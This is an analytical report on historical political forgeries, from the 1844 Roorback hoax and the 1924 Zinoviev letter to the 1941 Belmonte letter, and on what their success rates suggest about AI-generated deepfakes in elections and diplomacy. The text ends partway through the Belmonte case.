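# What Past Political Forgeries Predict About the Impact of AI-Generated Fakes

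## Forgeries, deepfakes and what it means to change an outcome

A political forgery is a document, image or recording made or altered to pass as someone else's genuine work or words, in the hope of influencing an election, a government or relations between states. Forgers used pens, scissors and printing presses long before computers. Software that generates faces, voices and video has made forgery much cheaper, and politicians, journalists and researchers have warned that AI-made fakes could decide elections.

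Some of those warnings rest on a case from 1924. On 25 October, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* printed a letter that appeared to carry orders from a Soviet official, Grigory Zinoviev, to British communists (Wynn, *Election Fraud! Read All About It!*). It was almost certainly a forgery. The publicity for Wondercast Studio's *The first deepfake election*, a podcast episode about AI and election law, says the letter brought down a government in four days and that the same could now happen "before breakfast".

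How seriously to take that depends on how often past forgeries changed who won or what a government did, and on what the successful ones had in common. The question matters in practice because many candidates in the 2026 American midterms embraced AI-generated advertisements, as Brumfiel reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026), while it remained unclear whether they would bring out voters.

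### Which fakes count

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos with swapped faces. Scholars have used it loosely since. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to help examine 826 peer-reviewed papers and found a definition, stated or implied, in 659 of them. Of those, 94.7% covered deceptive uses and 16.7% covered non-deceptive uses, with some covering both.

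Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that AI generates or substantially alters, whether or not it is meant to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. For example, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that deepfakes showed celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms, and that US intelligence held Russia responsible.

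European law defines deepfakes more broadly than this report does. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake must closely resemble its subject, the subject must exist or plausibly could exist, and the result must falsely appear authentic. The subject can be a place or an event as well as a person. An AI-generated picture of a burning polling station with nobody in it could therefore be a deepfake under European law. In this report it is synthetic media, and it becomes a forgery if somebody passes it off as a news photograph.

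A cheapfake is a deceptive image or recording made without AI, by cutting, slowing, mislabelling or staging. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), and the methods they list include Photoshop, lookalikes and old footage in a new context. The best-known example is a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed to make her seem drunk. It had more than two million views before the major news outlets reported that it was doctored, according to Brookings' *A short history of campaign dirty tricks before Twitter and Facebook*.

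Edited genuine footage can also be a cheapfake. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives circulated a real television interview with the Labour politician Keir Starmer, re-cut so that he appeared to have no answer to a question. The Conversation called the result a "manufactured silence". Trimming an interview for length is ordinary editing, but the result is a cheapfake when the cut changes what the person seems to have said or done.

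Leaks of genuine material differ from forgeries, although the two often appear in the same lists of dirty tricks. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and WikiLeaks published them just before the party's convention. The party's chair resigned. The damage came from what the emails contained, so we can learn about theft and timing from the episode, but little about what a fake can do.

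Openly labelled simulations are the hardest kind to classify. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a 30-second advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". The words were Schumer's own, as WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) notes. WBUR (2025) reported that he had given the line to a news site in print, that no footage of it existed, and that the video carried a small "AI generated" tag. The clip is a deepfake because Schumer never grinned and repeated the line on camera, but it is not a forgery as long as the label stays on and viewers can see it. A copy that loses the tag and passes for real footage is a forgery.

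The distinction matters for counting, because a large share of political deepfakes do not try to fool anybody. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026) reports a study of 70 examples from the 2024 US presidential race, in which 78.3% relied on humour, emotion or cultural reference and only 21.7% on deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a working paper on Taiwan and India, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. Counting every political deepfake as an attempted forgery could therefore overstate the threat four or five times over.

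The case counts in the following sections include forgeries, such as deepfakes passed off as real, and cheapfakes, such as deceptively edited footage. They exclude genuine leaks, labelled simulations and lies told without any forged object. For example, before the 2000 South Carolina primary, callers posing as pollsters asked Republican voters how they would feel about John McCain if he had fathered an illegitimate black child. The story was invented, and McCain lost, but the counts exclude it because the callers used no forged object. Such smears can help show how many votes a late accusation can move, which is a separate question from how well forgeries work.

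Because people know that fakes exist, a person can also gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a benefit called the liar's dividend. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes how suspicion of deepfakes grows into a general scepticism that leads people to reject things that are true. In April 2026, a database of political deepfakes that Roth and Gotsis consulted held 13 genuine items that someone had falsely called fake, though this counts only the cases its compilers noticed.

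### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, and it serves as the starting point of a forecast. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in eight weeks, but 14 of the builder's last 20 kitchens ran late. The customer can start with a 70% chance of delay rather than a guess based on the plans, and then adjust for particulars. If the tiles are already in the garage, the customer may lower that estimate.

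The reference class is the set of past cases chosen for comparison, and the choice can change the forecast a lot. Perhaps only four of those 20 kitchens involved knocking down a wall, as this one does, and all four ran late, while half of the town's 400 building jobs last year ran late. The four kitchens are the closest match, but a rate based on four cases is less stable than one based on 400. No formula determines which class to use, so a careful forecaster tries several and looks at how much the answers differ.

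*Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (Cardiff University, 2023), a philosophical essay, argues that most discussions of deepfakes took their evidence from imagined scenarios full of perfect fakes and ignored the long history of doctored pictures. It proposes American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s as the best historical model. Journalists then altered photographs so routinely that one editor wrote in 1898 that "everybody fakes". Readers did not stop believing photographs altogether. Photographers argued among themselves about faking, and the norms of photojournalism grew out of that argument.

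That is a reasonable class for asking whether people will lose faith in video in general. It suits elections less well, because a newspaper that embellished a street scene was not trying to reach voters just before a poll. The essay also described the deepfakes of its day, such as those of Presidents Zelensky and Putin, as too crude to be serious attempts at misinformation, and the tools have improved greatly since January 2023. Better tools are a reason to adjust a historical rate, but whether they are a reason to abandon it depends on whether poor quality limited the impact of earlier forgeries.

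Any historical success rate for forgeries also suffers from selection bias, because some cases, such as famous ones, are more likely to be recorded than others. If five of 100 forgeries changed a result, historians might write about all five but only 15 of the other 95. A reader who counted the published cases would find five successes in 20 and conclude that forgeries work a quarter of the time, when the true rate is one in 20. The rate among recorded cases therefore tends to be an upper limit on the true rate, and the gap between the two depends on how many failed forgeries went unrecorded.

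### The counterfactual and the four codes

A forgery changed an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Philosophers and historians call such a claim a counterfactual, because it describes events that did not happen. Nobody can observe the 1924 election without the letter, so people can only use polls, results in comparable places or what the participants wrote at the time to estimate how it would have gone.

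Showing that a fake circulated and that its target then lost does not show that the fake changed the outcome. *Beyond the deepfake hype* disputes the claim that Slovakia's 2023 election was the first swung by a deepfake, which commentators made because a pro-Russian candidate won after a fake recording came out. It points to other features of the Slovak electorate that made it receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Labour also lost after the 1924 letter appeared, but the historian Gill Bennett, in an article republished by Brewminate, judges that the Conservatives would have won anyway. Members of Parliament had already passed a motion of no confidence in the Labour government before the letter appeared, according to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*.

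A forgery decided an election if the runner-up would have won without it. The number of voters it had to move depends on the margin, which is the gap between winner and runner-up in percentage points of the vote. Suppose 100,000 people vote and split 51,000 to 49,000, a margin of two points. If the forgery made people switch from the loser to the winner, each switch widened the gap by two votes, so it decided the result only if more than 1,000 people switched, or 1% of those voting. If it only kept the loser's supporters at home, each of them widened the gap by one vote, so it had to keep more than 2,000 at home. At a margin of 20 points, more than 10,000 people would have had to switch.

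Each case in the sections that follow carries one of four codes:

- Decisive: the result would probably have been different without the fake. "Probably" means more likely than not, which is a lower bar than proof.
- Contributory: the fake added to a result that had other sufficient causes. It may have cost the loser votes, but the loser was losing already.
- No visible effect: nothing measurable followed.
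- Backfired: the fake hurt the side that used it.

In diplomacy and war, "result" means the decision the forger wanted to influence, such as a treaty, a dismissal or a declaration of war.

"No visible effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect". An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a fake that moved one voter in 100 would not show up in it, yet could matter in the two-point race above. In a landslide, an effect too small to see would also be too small to change the winner. The codes also track only outcomes, so a forgery that humiliates a party or ruins someone's private life without altering a vote can still be coded "no visible effect".

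### Six conditions

A success rate alone would treat a crude leaflet in a landslide the same as a front-page document in a very close race. Recording six conditions for every forgery, whether it succeeded or failed, allows finer comparisons. The failures are needed because if every decisive forgery reached a national newspaper, but so did every failed one, newspaper coverage would not explain why some succeeded.

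1. Acceptance by a gatekeeper, meaning a newspaper, broadcaster, official or agency whose acceptance makes a fake credible to others. A reader who would shrug at an anonymous sheet of paper may believe the same text on a front page.

2. The length of the rebuttal window, the time between a fake's appearance and the vote or decision it is meant to affect. Brookings points out that a company can recover from a smear, whereas American elections have a fixed end and nobody can re-run them. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise makes a deepfake's success depend on good timing, and on catching enough of a scattered online audience. A very short window can work against the forger too, if few people see the fake before they vote.

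3. Fit with what the audience already believed. The Conversation's article on the Starmer clip explains this through confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever agrees with one's existing views: people who disliked Starmer's position were happy to believe that Starmer had no answer. But those people were unlikely to vote Labour in the first place. A fake that fits perfectly may persuade only the persuaded.

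4. The closeness of the contest, or the fewness of the deciders. In a tight race, as Brookings observes, a lie that most people find outrageous needs only a small fraction of believers. Outside elections the deciders may be a cabinet, a general staff or one monarch, and then a forger has only a handful of minds to change.

5. The target's response. Candidates often hesitate, since a denial spreads the accusation further. In 2004 a veterans' group attacked John Kerry's war record, and Kerry's advisers held the candidate back for fear that hitting back would look angry and feed the story. The Navy confirmed in September that Kerry had earned the medals. The attack involved no forgery, but a forged document would have put the campaign in the same bind.

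6. Whether the deciders wanted a pretext. A government that has already resolved to break off talks may seize on a forged letter because it supplies a public reason. Such a forgery looks immensely powerful, since action follows at once and the officials themselves cite it. Yet the more the deciders wanted an excuse, the more likely it is that they would have found another, and the weaker the case for calling the forgery decisive.

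## Forgeries in election campaigns from 1844 to 2014

Historians still disagree about the effects of several of the best-known election forgeries, partly because the losers usually had other reasons to lose. Election forgeries should nonetheless be the easiest kind to judge, because officials count the votes afterwards and newspapers preserve the forged text.

### The Morey letter, 1880

On 20 October 1880, thirteen days before the American presidential election, the Republican candidate, James Garfield, received a telegram asking about a letter on "the Chinese question" that carried his signature. The letter was on House of Representatives stationery, dated 23 January 1880, and addressed to an H. L. Morey of the Employers Union in Lynn, Massachusetts. The writer defended the right of companies to buy labour wherever it was cheapest, and wanted to keep the existing treaty with China until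 manufacturers had the workers they needed.

Chinese immigration was a bitter issue in the West, where many white workers saw the immigrants as a threat to their jobs. Both parties had promised to restrict it, and Garfield had supported restriction when he accepted the nomination. If the Morey letter had been genuine, it would have exposed him as a hypocrite on the main issue in California.

A small New York newspaper, *Truth*, published the letter. The historian Andrew Gyory's *The Phony Document that Almost Cost a President His Election*, in History News Network, dates publication to 20 October. The National Park Service's *An 1880 “October Surprise”* gives 21 October, and *A Mere Mass of Error*, a History News Network extract from the book *The Great White Hoax*, gives 22 October. That left 11 to 13 days to rebut the letter before the election.

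Democrats distributed half a million copies of the letter in less than a week. They pasted it on walls, gave it to factory workers and schoolchildren, and translated it for voters who read other languages. Thousands of copies went to every town in California, according to the National Park Service.

Garfield privately called the letter "a base forgery" but was not quite sure, because a staff member might have written it and signed for him, as sometimes happened with minor correspondence. He sent a secretary to Washington to search the files and waited to see a reproduction of the handwriting. On 26 October, newspapers across the country printed his denial beside the forgery so that readers could compare the handwriting. In the six days before that, Democrats had presented his silence as a confession.

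Garfield was not completely silent. Swann Galleries, an auction house, catalogued two draft telegrams from him to Marshall Jewell, the chairman of the Republican National Committee. In one, Garfield asked Jewell to denounce the forgery on his behalf. Garfield's handwritten denial is dated 23 October, so part of the delay came from getting it into print.

Republicans then worked as hard as the Democrats had, hiring a special train to carry the denial to California and pasting the word "forgery" over Democratic posters. Detectives went to Lynn and found no H. L. Morey or Employers Union. Joan Kapsch, a park guide who wrote the National Park Service account, concludes that the forgers left their opponents too much time, and that most voters came to see the letter as a fake. Her first conclusion is well supported, but the second is a guess, since nobody polled voters in 1880. Investigators suspected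 *Truth* and the Democratic National Committee but never gathered enough evidence to convict anybody, and the forger remains unknown.

Garfield beat the Democrat, Winfield Scott Hancock, by 214 electoral votes to 155. Hancock needed 30 more, which New York alone would have supplied, but Garfield carried the state by about 21,000 votes, or roughly two points. The idea that the letter nearly cost Garfield the presidency comes from the popular vote, which does not decide the election. He won it by 1,898 votes out of more than nine million, or about 0.02 points.

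The letter may have changed the result in California, where the leading Democratic elector beat the leading Republican by 94 votes, 80,442 to 80,348. Hancock won five of the state's six electors. He lost the sixth only because about 500 Democrats struck David Terry, who had killed a US senator in a duel, off their ballots. The extract from *The Great White Hoax* attributes Garfield's loss of both California and Nevada to the forgery, but the claim is weaker for Nevada, which Hancock won more comfortably. If Garfield had won every elector in both states, his winning total would have risen from 214 to 222 electoral votes.

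The result in Colorado is a reason to be cautious about how much the letter moved Western voters. Denver newspapers reported its contents within a day, and printing plates of the image followed by train. On 31 October a mob burned Chinese homes and businesses in the city and killed a man named Lu Yang. Two days later Garfield carried Colorado by more than five points.

The code for the presidency is "no visible effect", because Garfield won and the electors the letter may have moved were too few to change the result. The letter was probably decisive for California's five electors. About 50 people switching sides would have closed the gap, and Democrats had covered the state with a forgery about the issue that most angered its voters. Other things could also have moved 50 people, including doubts about Garfield from before October. The codes don't cover the violence in Denver, which was the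 worst harm the letter did.

Eight years later Republicans used a similar trick. George Osgoodby, a California Republican, wrote to the British ambassador as "Charles Murchison", an English-born voter who wanted to know which candidate would be better for England. The ambassador favoured the Democratic president, Grover Cleveland, and Republicans published his reply about two weeks before the vote. Cleveland won the popular vote but lost New York, which had many Irish voters, by about one point, and therefore lost the presidency. History News Network's *Dirty Campaign Trick* presents the letter as the cause. The counts exclude this episode because the published reply was genuine, which puts it with leaks and stings.

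### The Zinoviev letter, 1924

Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government lost a vote of confidence on 8 October 1924, the day before the text of the forged Zinoviev Letter reached the headquarters of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. The popular version of the case is nevertheless that the letter brought down the government. EBSCO's *Forged Communist Letter Brings Down British Government* puts this version in its title, and British Online Archives' *The substance of the “Zinoviev Letter” . . . was a gross forgery* (2024) describes it as customary among scholars and commentators. It remains unclear how far the letter affected the general election on 29 October.

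Nobody in Britain ever saw an original of the Zinoviev letter. According to the Conservative peer and historian Alistair Lexden, MI6 officers in Riga, Latvia, sent an English text by telegram. Zinoviev headed the Comintern, the Soviet body for spreading revolution abroad. In the text, he appeared to tell British communists to press for ratification of MacDonald's treaties with the Soviet Union and to step up agitation in the armed forces.

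In 1998 the Labour foreign secretary, Robin Cook, asked Gill Bennett, then chief historian of the Foreign Office, to investigate the Zinoviev letter. Bennett concluded that it was unlikely to be genuine. Nobody has proved who wrote it, but Ivan Pokrovsky, an anti-Bolshevik Russian spy, may have forged it with the knowledge and perhaps the help of British intelligence officers in Riga.

How the letter reached the newspapers is better documented. Donald im Thurn, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, told Conservative Central Office that the letter existed and obtained a promise of £10,000, but he could not supply a copy. Lexden suspects that Joseph Ball, a serving MI5 officer who later became the party's director of publicity, supplied one, but no document proves it.

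The *Daily Mail*, which sold nearly two million copies a day, gave the text to its rivals the day before publication, so every newspaper carried the story on 25 October. The Foreign Office also appeared to vouch for the letter. That left four days to rebut it before the election. Zinoviev's telegram calling the letter a "gross falsification" reached the Trades Union Congress on 26 October, according to documents at the University of Warwick, but MacDonald's attempts to cast doubt on the letter did not change the story before polling day.

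| Party | Votes, 1924 | Share, 1923 | Share, 1924 | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 7,854,523 | 38.0% | 46.8% | 258 | 412 |
| Labour | 5,489,087 | 30.7% | 33.3% | 191 | 151 |
| Liberal | 2,928,737 | 29.7% | 17.8% | 158 | 40 |

The Conservatives beat Labour by 13.5 points and won 412 seats, 104 more than the 308 they needed for a majority. The letter would have had to win them at least 105 of those seats to have prevented a hung parliament. Even in a hung parliament, Labour could not have stayed in office without help from the Liberals, who had just voted to bring it down.

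In Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, Bennett says the Conservatives "were always going to win" because they had reunited and reorganised after splitting over free trade in 1923. MacDonald was outraged by the letter, but the result did not surprise him and he did not blame it on the forgery.

Labour's gain of a million votes, which writers who play down the letter often cite, is weaker evidence than it sounds because the party fielded 87 more candidates than in 1923. The average Labour candidate won roughly 10,500 votes in 1923 and 10,700 in 1924. Turnout rose by almost six points, which should have raised the average, but new candidates tend to stand in weaker seats, which should have lowered it. These figures are consistent with the letter losing Labour no votes or a few hundred in each seat.

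The Liberals lost far more. The Conservatives gained 106 seats from them and only 55 from Labour. Lexden argues that the letter helped drive nervous Liberals to the Conservatives, and many historians agree that it sped up a Liberal collapse already under way. The party could afford only 339 candidates for 615 seats, so Liberal voters in nearly half of them had to choose another party or stay at home. A last-minute scare about communism could plausibly have pushed such voters to the right.

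But the Liberals were also short of money, had put Labour into office and then turned on it, and had lost their best issue when the Conservatives dropped their plan for tariffs. The Conservatives had already been beating them in by-elections earlier in 1924 with the same warnings about Bolshevism, and distributed 36 million leaflets in the general election campaign. The forgery appeared to prove what voters had been hearing for years.

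The letter is coded as contributory. This fits both Wynn's judgement that it contributed to Labour's sweeping defeat and Bennett's view that it did not cause the defeat. They differ mainly over how much the letter added, and no opinion polls exist to settle that. Wynn also points to the treaties, which the new government abandoned, but the Conservatives had campaigned against them before the letter appeared, so that decision also had another sufficient cause.

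Labour politicians have invoked the Zinoviev letter in every decade since the 1924 campaign as proof that the establishment cheats. Some historians argue that this let the party avoid facing its own failures in office. MacDonald did not use the letter as an excuse, and Bennett recommends his example to other defeated politicians.

### The Tydings photograph, 1950

Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator from Maryland, chaired the Senate inquiry into Joseph McCarthy's charges that communists had infiltrated the State Department. In July 1950 the inquiry's majority dismissed the charges as "a fraud and a hoax". Tydings was up for re-election that November, and McCarthy's staff worked for his Republican challenger, John Marshall Butler.

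They helped to produce a four-page tabloid, *From the Record*. Its last page carried a picture of Tydings listening attentively to Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Tydings Affair* shows that the picture joined a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to a radio to a 1940 photograph of Browder giving a speech. Popular accounts still credit the picture with ending Tydings's career, including Ghosts of DC's *How Joe McCarthy’s Doctored Photo Ended Sen. Millard Tydings in 1950* (2026).

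Few forgeries have been investigated so thoroughly. A Senate subcommittee of two Democrats and two Republicans heard 49 witnesses under oath, and the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration published the findings in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951). McCarthy's office had supplied staff for the research, the pictures and the printing. Senior people at the *Washington Times-Herald* had helped write and produce the tabloid, and the newspaper charged very little to print it. The tabloid named a group called Young Democrats for Butler as its publisher, but the group had neither published it nor paid for it. Butler's campaign manager, Jon Jonkel, told the subcommittee that he had disapproved of the picture.

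In its last days, the campaign circulated 303,206 copies of the tabloid by post and by hand, and workers gave out more at polling places. Butler saw a copy five days before the vote, so there were probably five days or less to rebut it. There was no time to rebut it for voters who first saw it at the polls.

The Tydings picture counts as a forgery, specifically a cheapfake, although its caption identified it as a composite. Openly labelled simulations do not count as forgeries, but viewers cannot be expected to notice a word in small type, and the subcommittee found that the makers had prepared the picture to look at first sight like a real photograph.

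Butler won by 43,111 votes, or 7.0 points. To produce that margin by switching votes, the tabloid would have had to convert about one voter for every 14 copies distributed. The senators wrote that nobody could measure the tabloid's influence, that it clearly had "some effect", and that the election did not "turn on it alone". The other causes they named included a statewide revolt against a sales tax and a national swing to the Republicans.

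The official returns in the Maryland State Archives' *Maryland Manual, 1951-52* support them. The Democratic governor, William Preston Lane, also lost that day, by 369,807 votes to 275,824. His margin of defeat was 14.6 points, twice as large as Tydings's. If the forgery had destroyed Tydings, he should have trailed the rest of his party, but he ran ahead of its candidate for governor. This doesn't prove that the tabloid had no effect. Lane had been through a vicious primary and was blamed for the sales tax, and Tydings might have run further ahead of him without the smear.

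Tydings gave much the same explanation within days of losing. In a magazine interview published on 17 November, he blamed the bitter primary for splitting the party and called the propaganda "secondary". Senator William Jenner, an Indiana Republican who rejected the committee's findings, quoted the interview at length in a dissent, Jenner (1951), in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950*. Jenner wanted to show that voters had punished Tydings for mishandling the communist inquiry, so he had reason to make the tabloid look unimportant. But the words are Tydings's own, and they predate the formal complaint of December, which may reflect either further thought or self-interest.

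This case is coded as contributory. The photograph was only one item in a wider attack on Tydings's loyalty, which included articles blaming the senator for casualties in Korea, so its own effect was smaller than the tabloid's. The senators did not recommend unseating Butler, but they proposed a ban on deceptive composites in campaigns and wanted its drafters to consider voice recordings and motion pictures as well as newspaper photographs.

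### The "Canuck" letter, 1972

In early 1972 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine was the favourite for the Democratic nomination to run against President Richard Nixon. On 24 February, twelve days before the New Hampshire primary, the conservative *Manchester Union Leader* published a letter in a childish hand with a Florida postmark. The writer, "Paul Morrison", described hearing a Muskie aide use an insulting word for French-speaking Canadians at a drug-treatment centre. When Morrison asked what the word meant, Muskie supposedly laughed and said, "Come to New England and see." A large part of the New Hampshire electorate was of French-Canadian descent.

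Two days later Muskie stood outside the newspaper's offices, denounced its editor, William Loeb, and appeared to cry, though some witnesses thought the tears were melting snow. Loeb had also published unkind remarks about Muskie's wife, Jane, and much of Muskie's anger was about those. Later that year *The Washington Post* traced the letter to the dirty-tricks campaign of Nixon's re-election committee, according to History News Network's *The Democrat who cried (maybe) in New Hampshire*. Brookings names Kenneth Clawson, a White House aide, as the writer, though Clawson denied it.

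Muskie won the primary anyway, by about 46% to 37% over George McGovern. Reporters had expected a bigger victory for a senator from a neighboring state and treated the result as a setback. Muskie finished fourth in Florida a week later and in Wisconsin in April, and stopped campaigning before the end of that month. McGovern won the nomination and lost 49 states to Nixon in November.

Muskie believed that the outburst had doomed his campaign, and Brookings agrees that the narrow win in New Hampshire devastated it. This is plausible, because donors and reporters in a crowded primary season drop a front-runner who looks weak, so a small early shock can grow. But each step has another possible cause. The attack on Jane Muskie, which did not depend on the forged letter, might have provoked the outburst by itself. McGovern had built a strong organisation and had support from opponents of the Vietnam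 War. In Florida, George Wallace won with more than 40% of the vote by campaigning against school busing, an issue unrelated to Muskie's outburst.

The letter's code is "contributory", which is less certain than the codes for 1924 and 1950. Vote totals can't isolate the letter's effect, because any damage it did depended on Muskie losing his temper and on the press coverage that followed, and several weeks of other contests came afterward. The case for "decisive" would be much stronger if there were evidence that Muskie would have kept calm without the letter and that donors left because of his outburst, but nobody has produced it.

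### Six shorter cases

**The Roorback hoax, 1844.** The National Park Service traces last-minute tricks in presidential campaigns back at least to the accusation that James K. Polk, the Democratic candidate, branded slaves. In August 1844 a newspaper in Ithaca, New York, that supported the rival Whig party printed an extract from the supposed travels of a fictitious Baron Roorback, who described meeting a gang of slaves with Polk's initials burned into their shoulders. The forger, whose identity remains uncertain, had copied a passage from a genuine travel book and inserted the part about Polk. Larger Whig newspapers reprinted it. Democrats had more than two months before the vote to rebut the story, and they found the original passage within weeks. Polk won by about 1.4 points nationally and by some 5,000 votes in New York, which decided the election. The usual explanation for New York is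 that a small anti-slavery party drew nearly 16,000 votes there, many of them from Polk's opponent, Henry Clay. "Roorback" became a word for a campaign lie, but nothing shows that the exposure won Polk votes, so this report codes the hoax as "no visible effect".

**The Cohen Plan, 1937.** On 30 September 1937 the Brazilian government announced that the army had discovered a communist plan for revolution. Captain Olímpio Mourão Filho, an officer who worked for the fascist-inspired Integralist movement, had written the document, and he later described it as an exercise imagining a communist rising. The army's general staff passed it off as a real plot. Congress approved emergency powers within about a day, which left almost no time for rebuttal. On 10 November President Getúlio Vargas closed Congress and cancelled the election due in January 1938, so there is no vote margin to report. He ruled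 as a dictator until 1945, and a general admitted the fraud that year. The document had enormous visible consequences, but Vargas and the army's leaders were already preparing to stay in power, and an ally had been drafting the new constitution. The forgery is coded as contributory because they wanted a pretext and would probably have found another.

**The Brandi letter, 1955.** In September 1955, 16 days before the vote, the Brazilian newspaper owner and politician Carlos Lacerda published a letter that appeared to come from an Argentine deputy named Brandi. It linked João Goulart, a candidate for vice-president, to a plan to import arms and organise workers with help from the Argentine leader Juan Perón. After polling day, an army inquiry concluded that Argentine forgers had made the letter. Brazilians elected their vice-president separately, which makes the letter's effect easier to judge.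 Goulart won by about 200,000 votes, or between two and three percentage points, and received more votes than Juscelino Kubitschek, who won the presidency on the same alliance's ticket. Goulart had the backing of the unions and of voters loyal to the late President Vargas. The letter may have reduced his margin, but there is no evidence that it did, and the case is coded "no visible effect".

**The St Kitts documents, 1989.** In August 1989, about three months before India's general election, a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that Ajeya Singh, son of the opposition leader V. P. Singh, held $21 million in a bank on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Indian newspapers picked up the story, and the supporting documents named his father as beneficiary. Indian investigators later treated the documents as forgeries, and several people were charged, including the former prime minister P. V. Narasimha Rao,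 who had been foreign minister in 1989. The courts cleared Rao, and nobody was finally held responsible. The governing Congress party fell from more than 400 seats to 197, and V. P. Singh became prime minister at the head of a minority coalition. He had built his campaign on the scandal over bribes in the government's purchase of Bofors artillery, which voters had been hearing about for two years. The forged counter-accusation did not visibly blunt that scandal, so the case is coded "no visible effect".

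**The Killian documents, 2004.** On 8 September the American network CBS broadcast memos that appeared to show favouritism towards George W. Bush during his service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. Their supposed author, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, had died in 1984. Within hours bloggers pointed out that the typing looked like the output of a modern word processor. CBS's source, the retired Guard officer Bill Burkett, changed his account of where the papers came from, and on 20 September the network conceded that it could not authenticate them. An independent panel severely criticised the reporting but did not rule on whether the memos were forged, so the case remains formally disputed. The rebuttal window before the election was eight weeks, and critics needed about two to win that concession. Bush won by 2.4 points in a campaign about Iraq, terrorism and the economy.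 The story damaged CBS, which dismissed a producer and asked three others to resign, and it discouraged further questions about Bush's service. No measured change in votes followed, so the code is "no visible effect" rather than "backfired".

**The Trias account, 2014.** In October 2014, two weeks before an unofficial vote on Catalan independence, the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* reported that Xavier Trias, the mayor of Barcelona and a Catalan nationalist, had held 12.9 million euros in a Swiss bank. The story cited a police investigation. The bank, UBS, stated within days that Trias had no account there. Later disclosures about a covert police operation against Catalan politicians pointed to officers as the source, but it is not known for certain who invented the account. This case fits the definition of a forgery least well, because readers saw a newspaper's version of police information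 rather than a forged bank statement. Trias lost the city in May 2015 by about 2.5 points to Ada Colau, a campaigner against evictions, and has blamed the story. But the bank had issued its denial seven months earlier, and Trias's party was also suffering from its founder's confession of hidden money abroad and from anger over austerity. The code is "no visible effect", although the small margin makes this less certain than in the Brazilian and Indian cases.

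## Forgeries in diplomacy and war

A forger who wants to change a foreign policy needs to convince only a few people, but those people can check a document in ways that voters can't. They can compare handwriting, ask an embassy whether a minister was in office on the date of a letter, and hold a document back for months while they examine it. They don't always make these checks, particularly if an allied intelligence service supplied the document and asked them to protect its source.

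There is also no vote count to help measure a forgery's effect on diplomacy or war. Historians have to use telegrams, minutes and later inquiries to work out what influenced a government's decision, and intelligence files may stay closed for 50 years or more.

The hardest problem is to separate causes from pretexts. A forgery is a cause if decision-makers would have acted differently without it, and a pretext if they had already chosen to act and used it as justification, whether or not they believed it. A pretext can still matter, because it may hasten the action or win over a parliament or an ally, but it is at most a contributing factor.

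To tell the two apart, we can look at what decision-makers intended before the document arrived, who doubted it and when, and what the decision-makers did after it was exposed. A government that doesn't change course after the exposure probably didn't depend on the forgery. But it may also have stayed on course because its decision was hard to reverse, for example if its army was already fighting.

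### The Ems dispatch, 1870

On 13 July 1870 the French ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, approached King Wilhelm I of Prussia in the spa town of Ems. A relative of the king had just withdrawn as a candidate for the Spanish throne, and Benedetti wanted Wilhelm to promise that the family would never put forward another. Wilhelm refused and later sent an aide to tell Benedetti there was nothing more to discuss. An official at Ems telegraphed an account to the Prussian minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, and added that the king would let Bismarck decide whether to give the news to the press.

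Bismarck cut the Ems telegram heavily before releasing it. In the short version, the Prussian king appeared to have turned the French ambassador away with contempt. It reached Paris the next day, and France declared war on 19 July 1870.

The Ems Dispatch is a close case. Bismarck edited a telegram in much the same way as someone recutting a recording of a genuine interview, which would be a cheapfake. The counts exclude the dispatch because he published it as the Prussian government's own announcement, with the king's permission, and did not present it as the full text of the telegram.

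The Ems dispatch is a useful example of a pretext. Benedetti, the one Frenchman who was there, described no insult in his reports, which reached the French ministers before they asked parliament for war credits on 15 July. The ministers could have checked the Prussian version against his. Bismarck, who wanted the war, boasted in his memoirs that his edit had provoked it, but this is weak evidence because he was claiming credit. If the dispatch were in the counts, it would be coded "contributory".

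### The Belmonte letter, 1941

In the summer of 1941, British intelligence officers told American officials that they had intercepted a letter carried by a German courier, Fritz Fenthol. It appeared to be from Major Elías Belmonte, Bolivia's military attaché in Berlin, to Ernst Wendler, head of the German legation in La Paz. In it, Belmonte appeared to write that the time was near for a coup against Bolivia's weak and pro-capitalist government. British Security Coordination, a British intelligence office in New York, had forged the letter and invented the plot.

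Britain was fighting Germany and wanted the United States to join the war, and Nazi plots in the Americas were a good argument for joining. Colgate University's *We expect countries to share false information with enemies* describes research by the political scientist Danielle Lupton and two colleagues, who used declassified British and American files. They explain the deception partly by the personal trust between British and American officials. The Americans also had weaker intelligence services and could not check the letter themselves.

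The letter gained credibility as it moved from one government to the next. In July the American minister in La Paz, Douglas Jenkins, gave a photocopy to the Bolivian foreign minister. The Americans vouched for their source but admitted they could not confirm the signature because they had no sample of Belmonte's handwriting. Bolivian officers then said the signature was Belmonte's. Each government could then cite the other's confidence in the letter.

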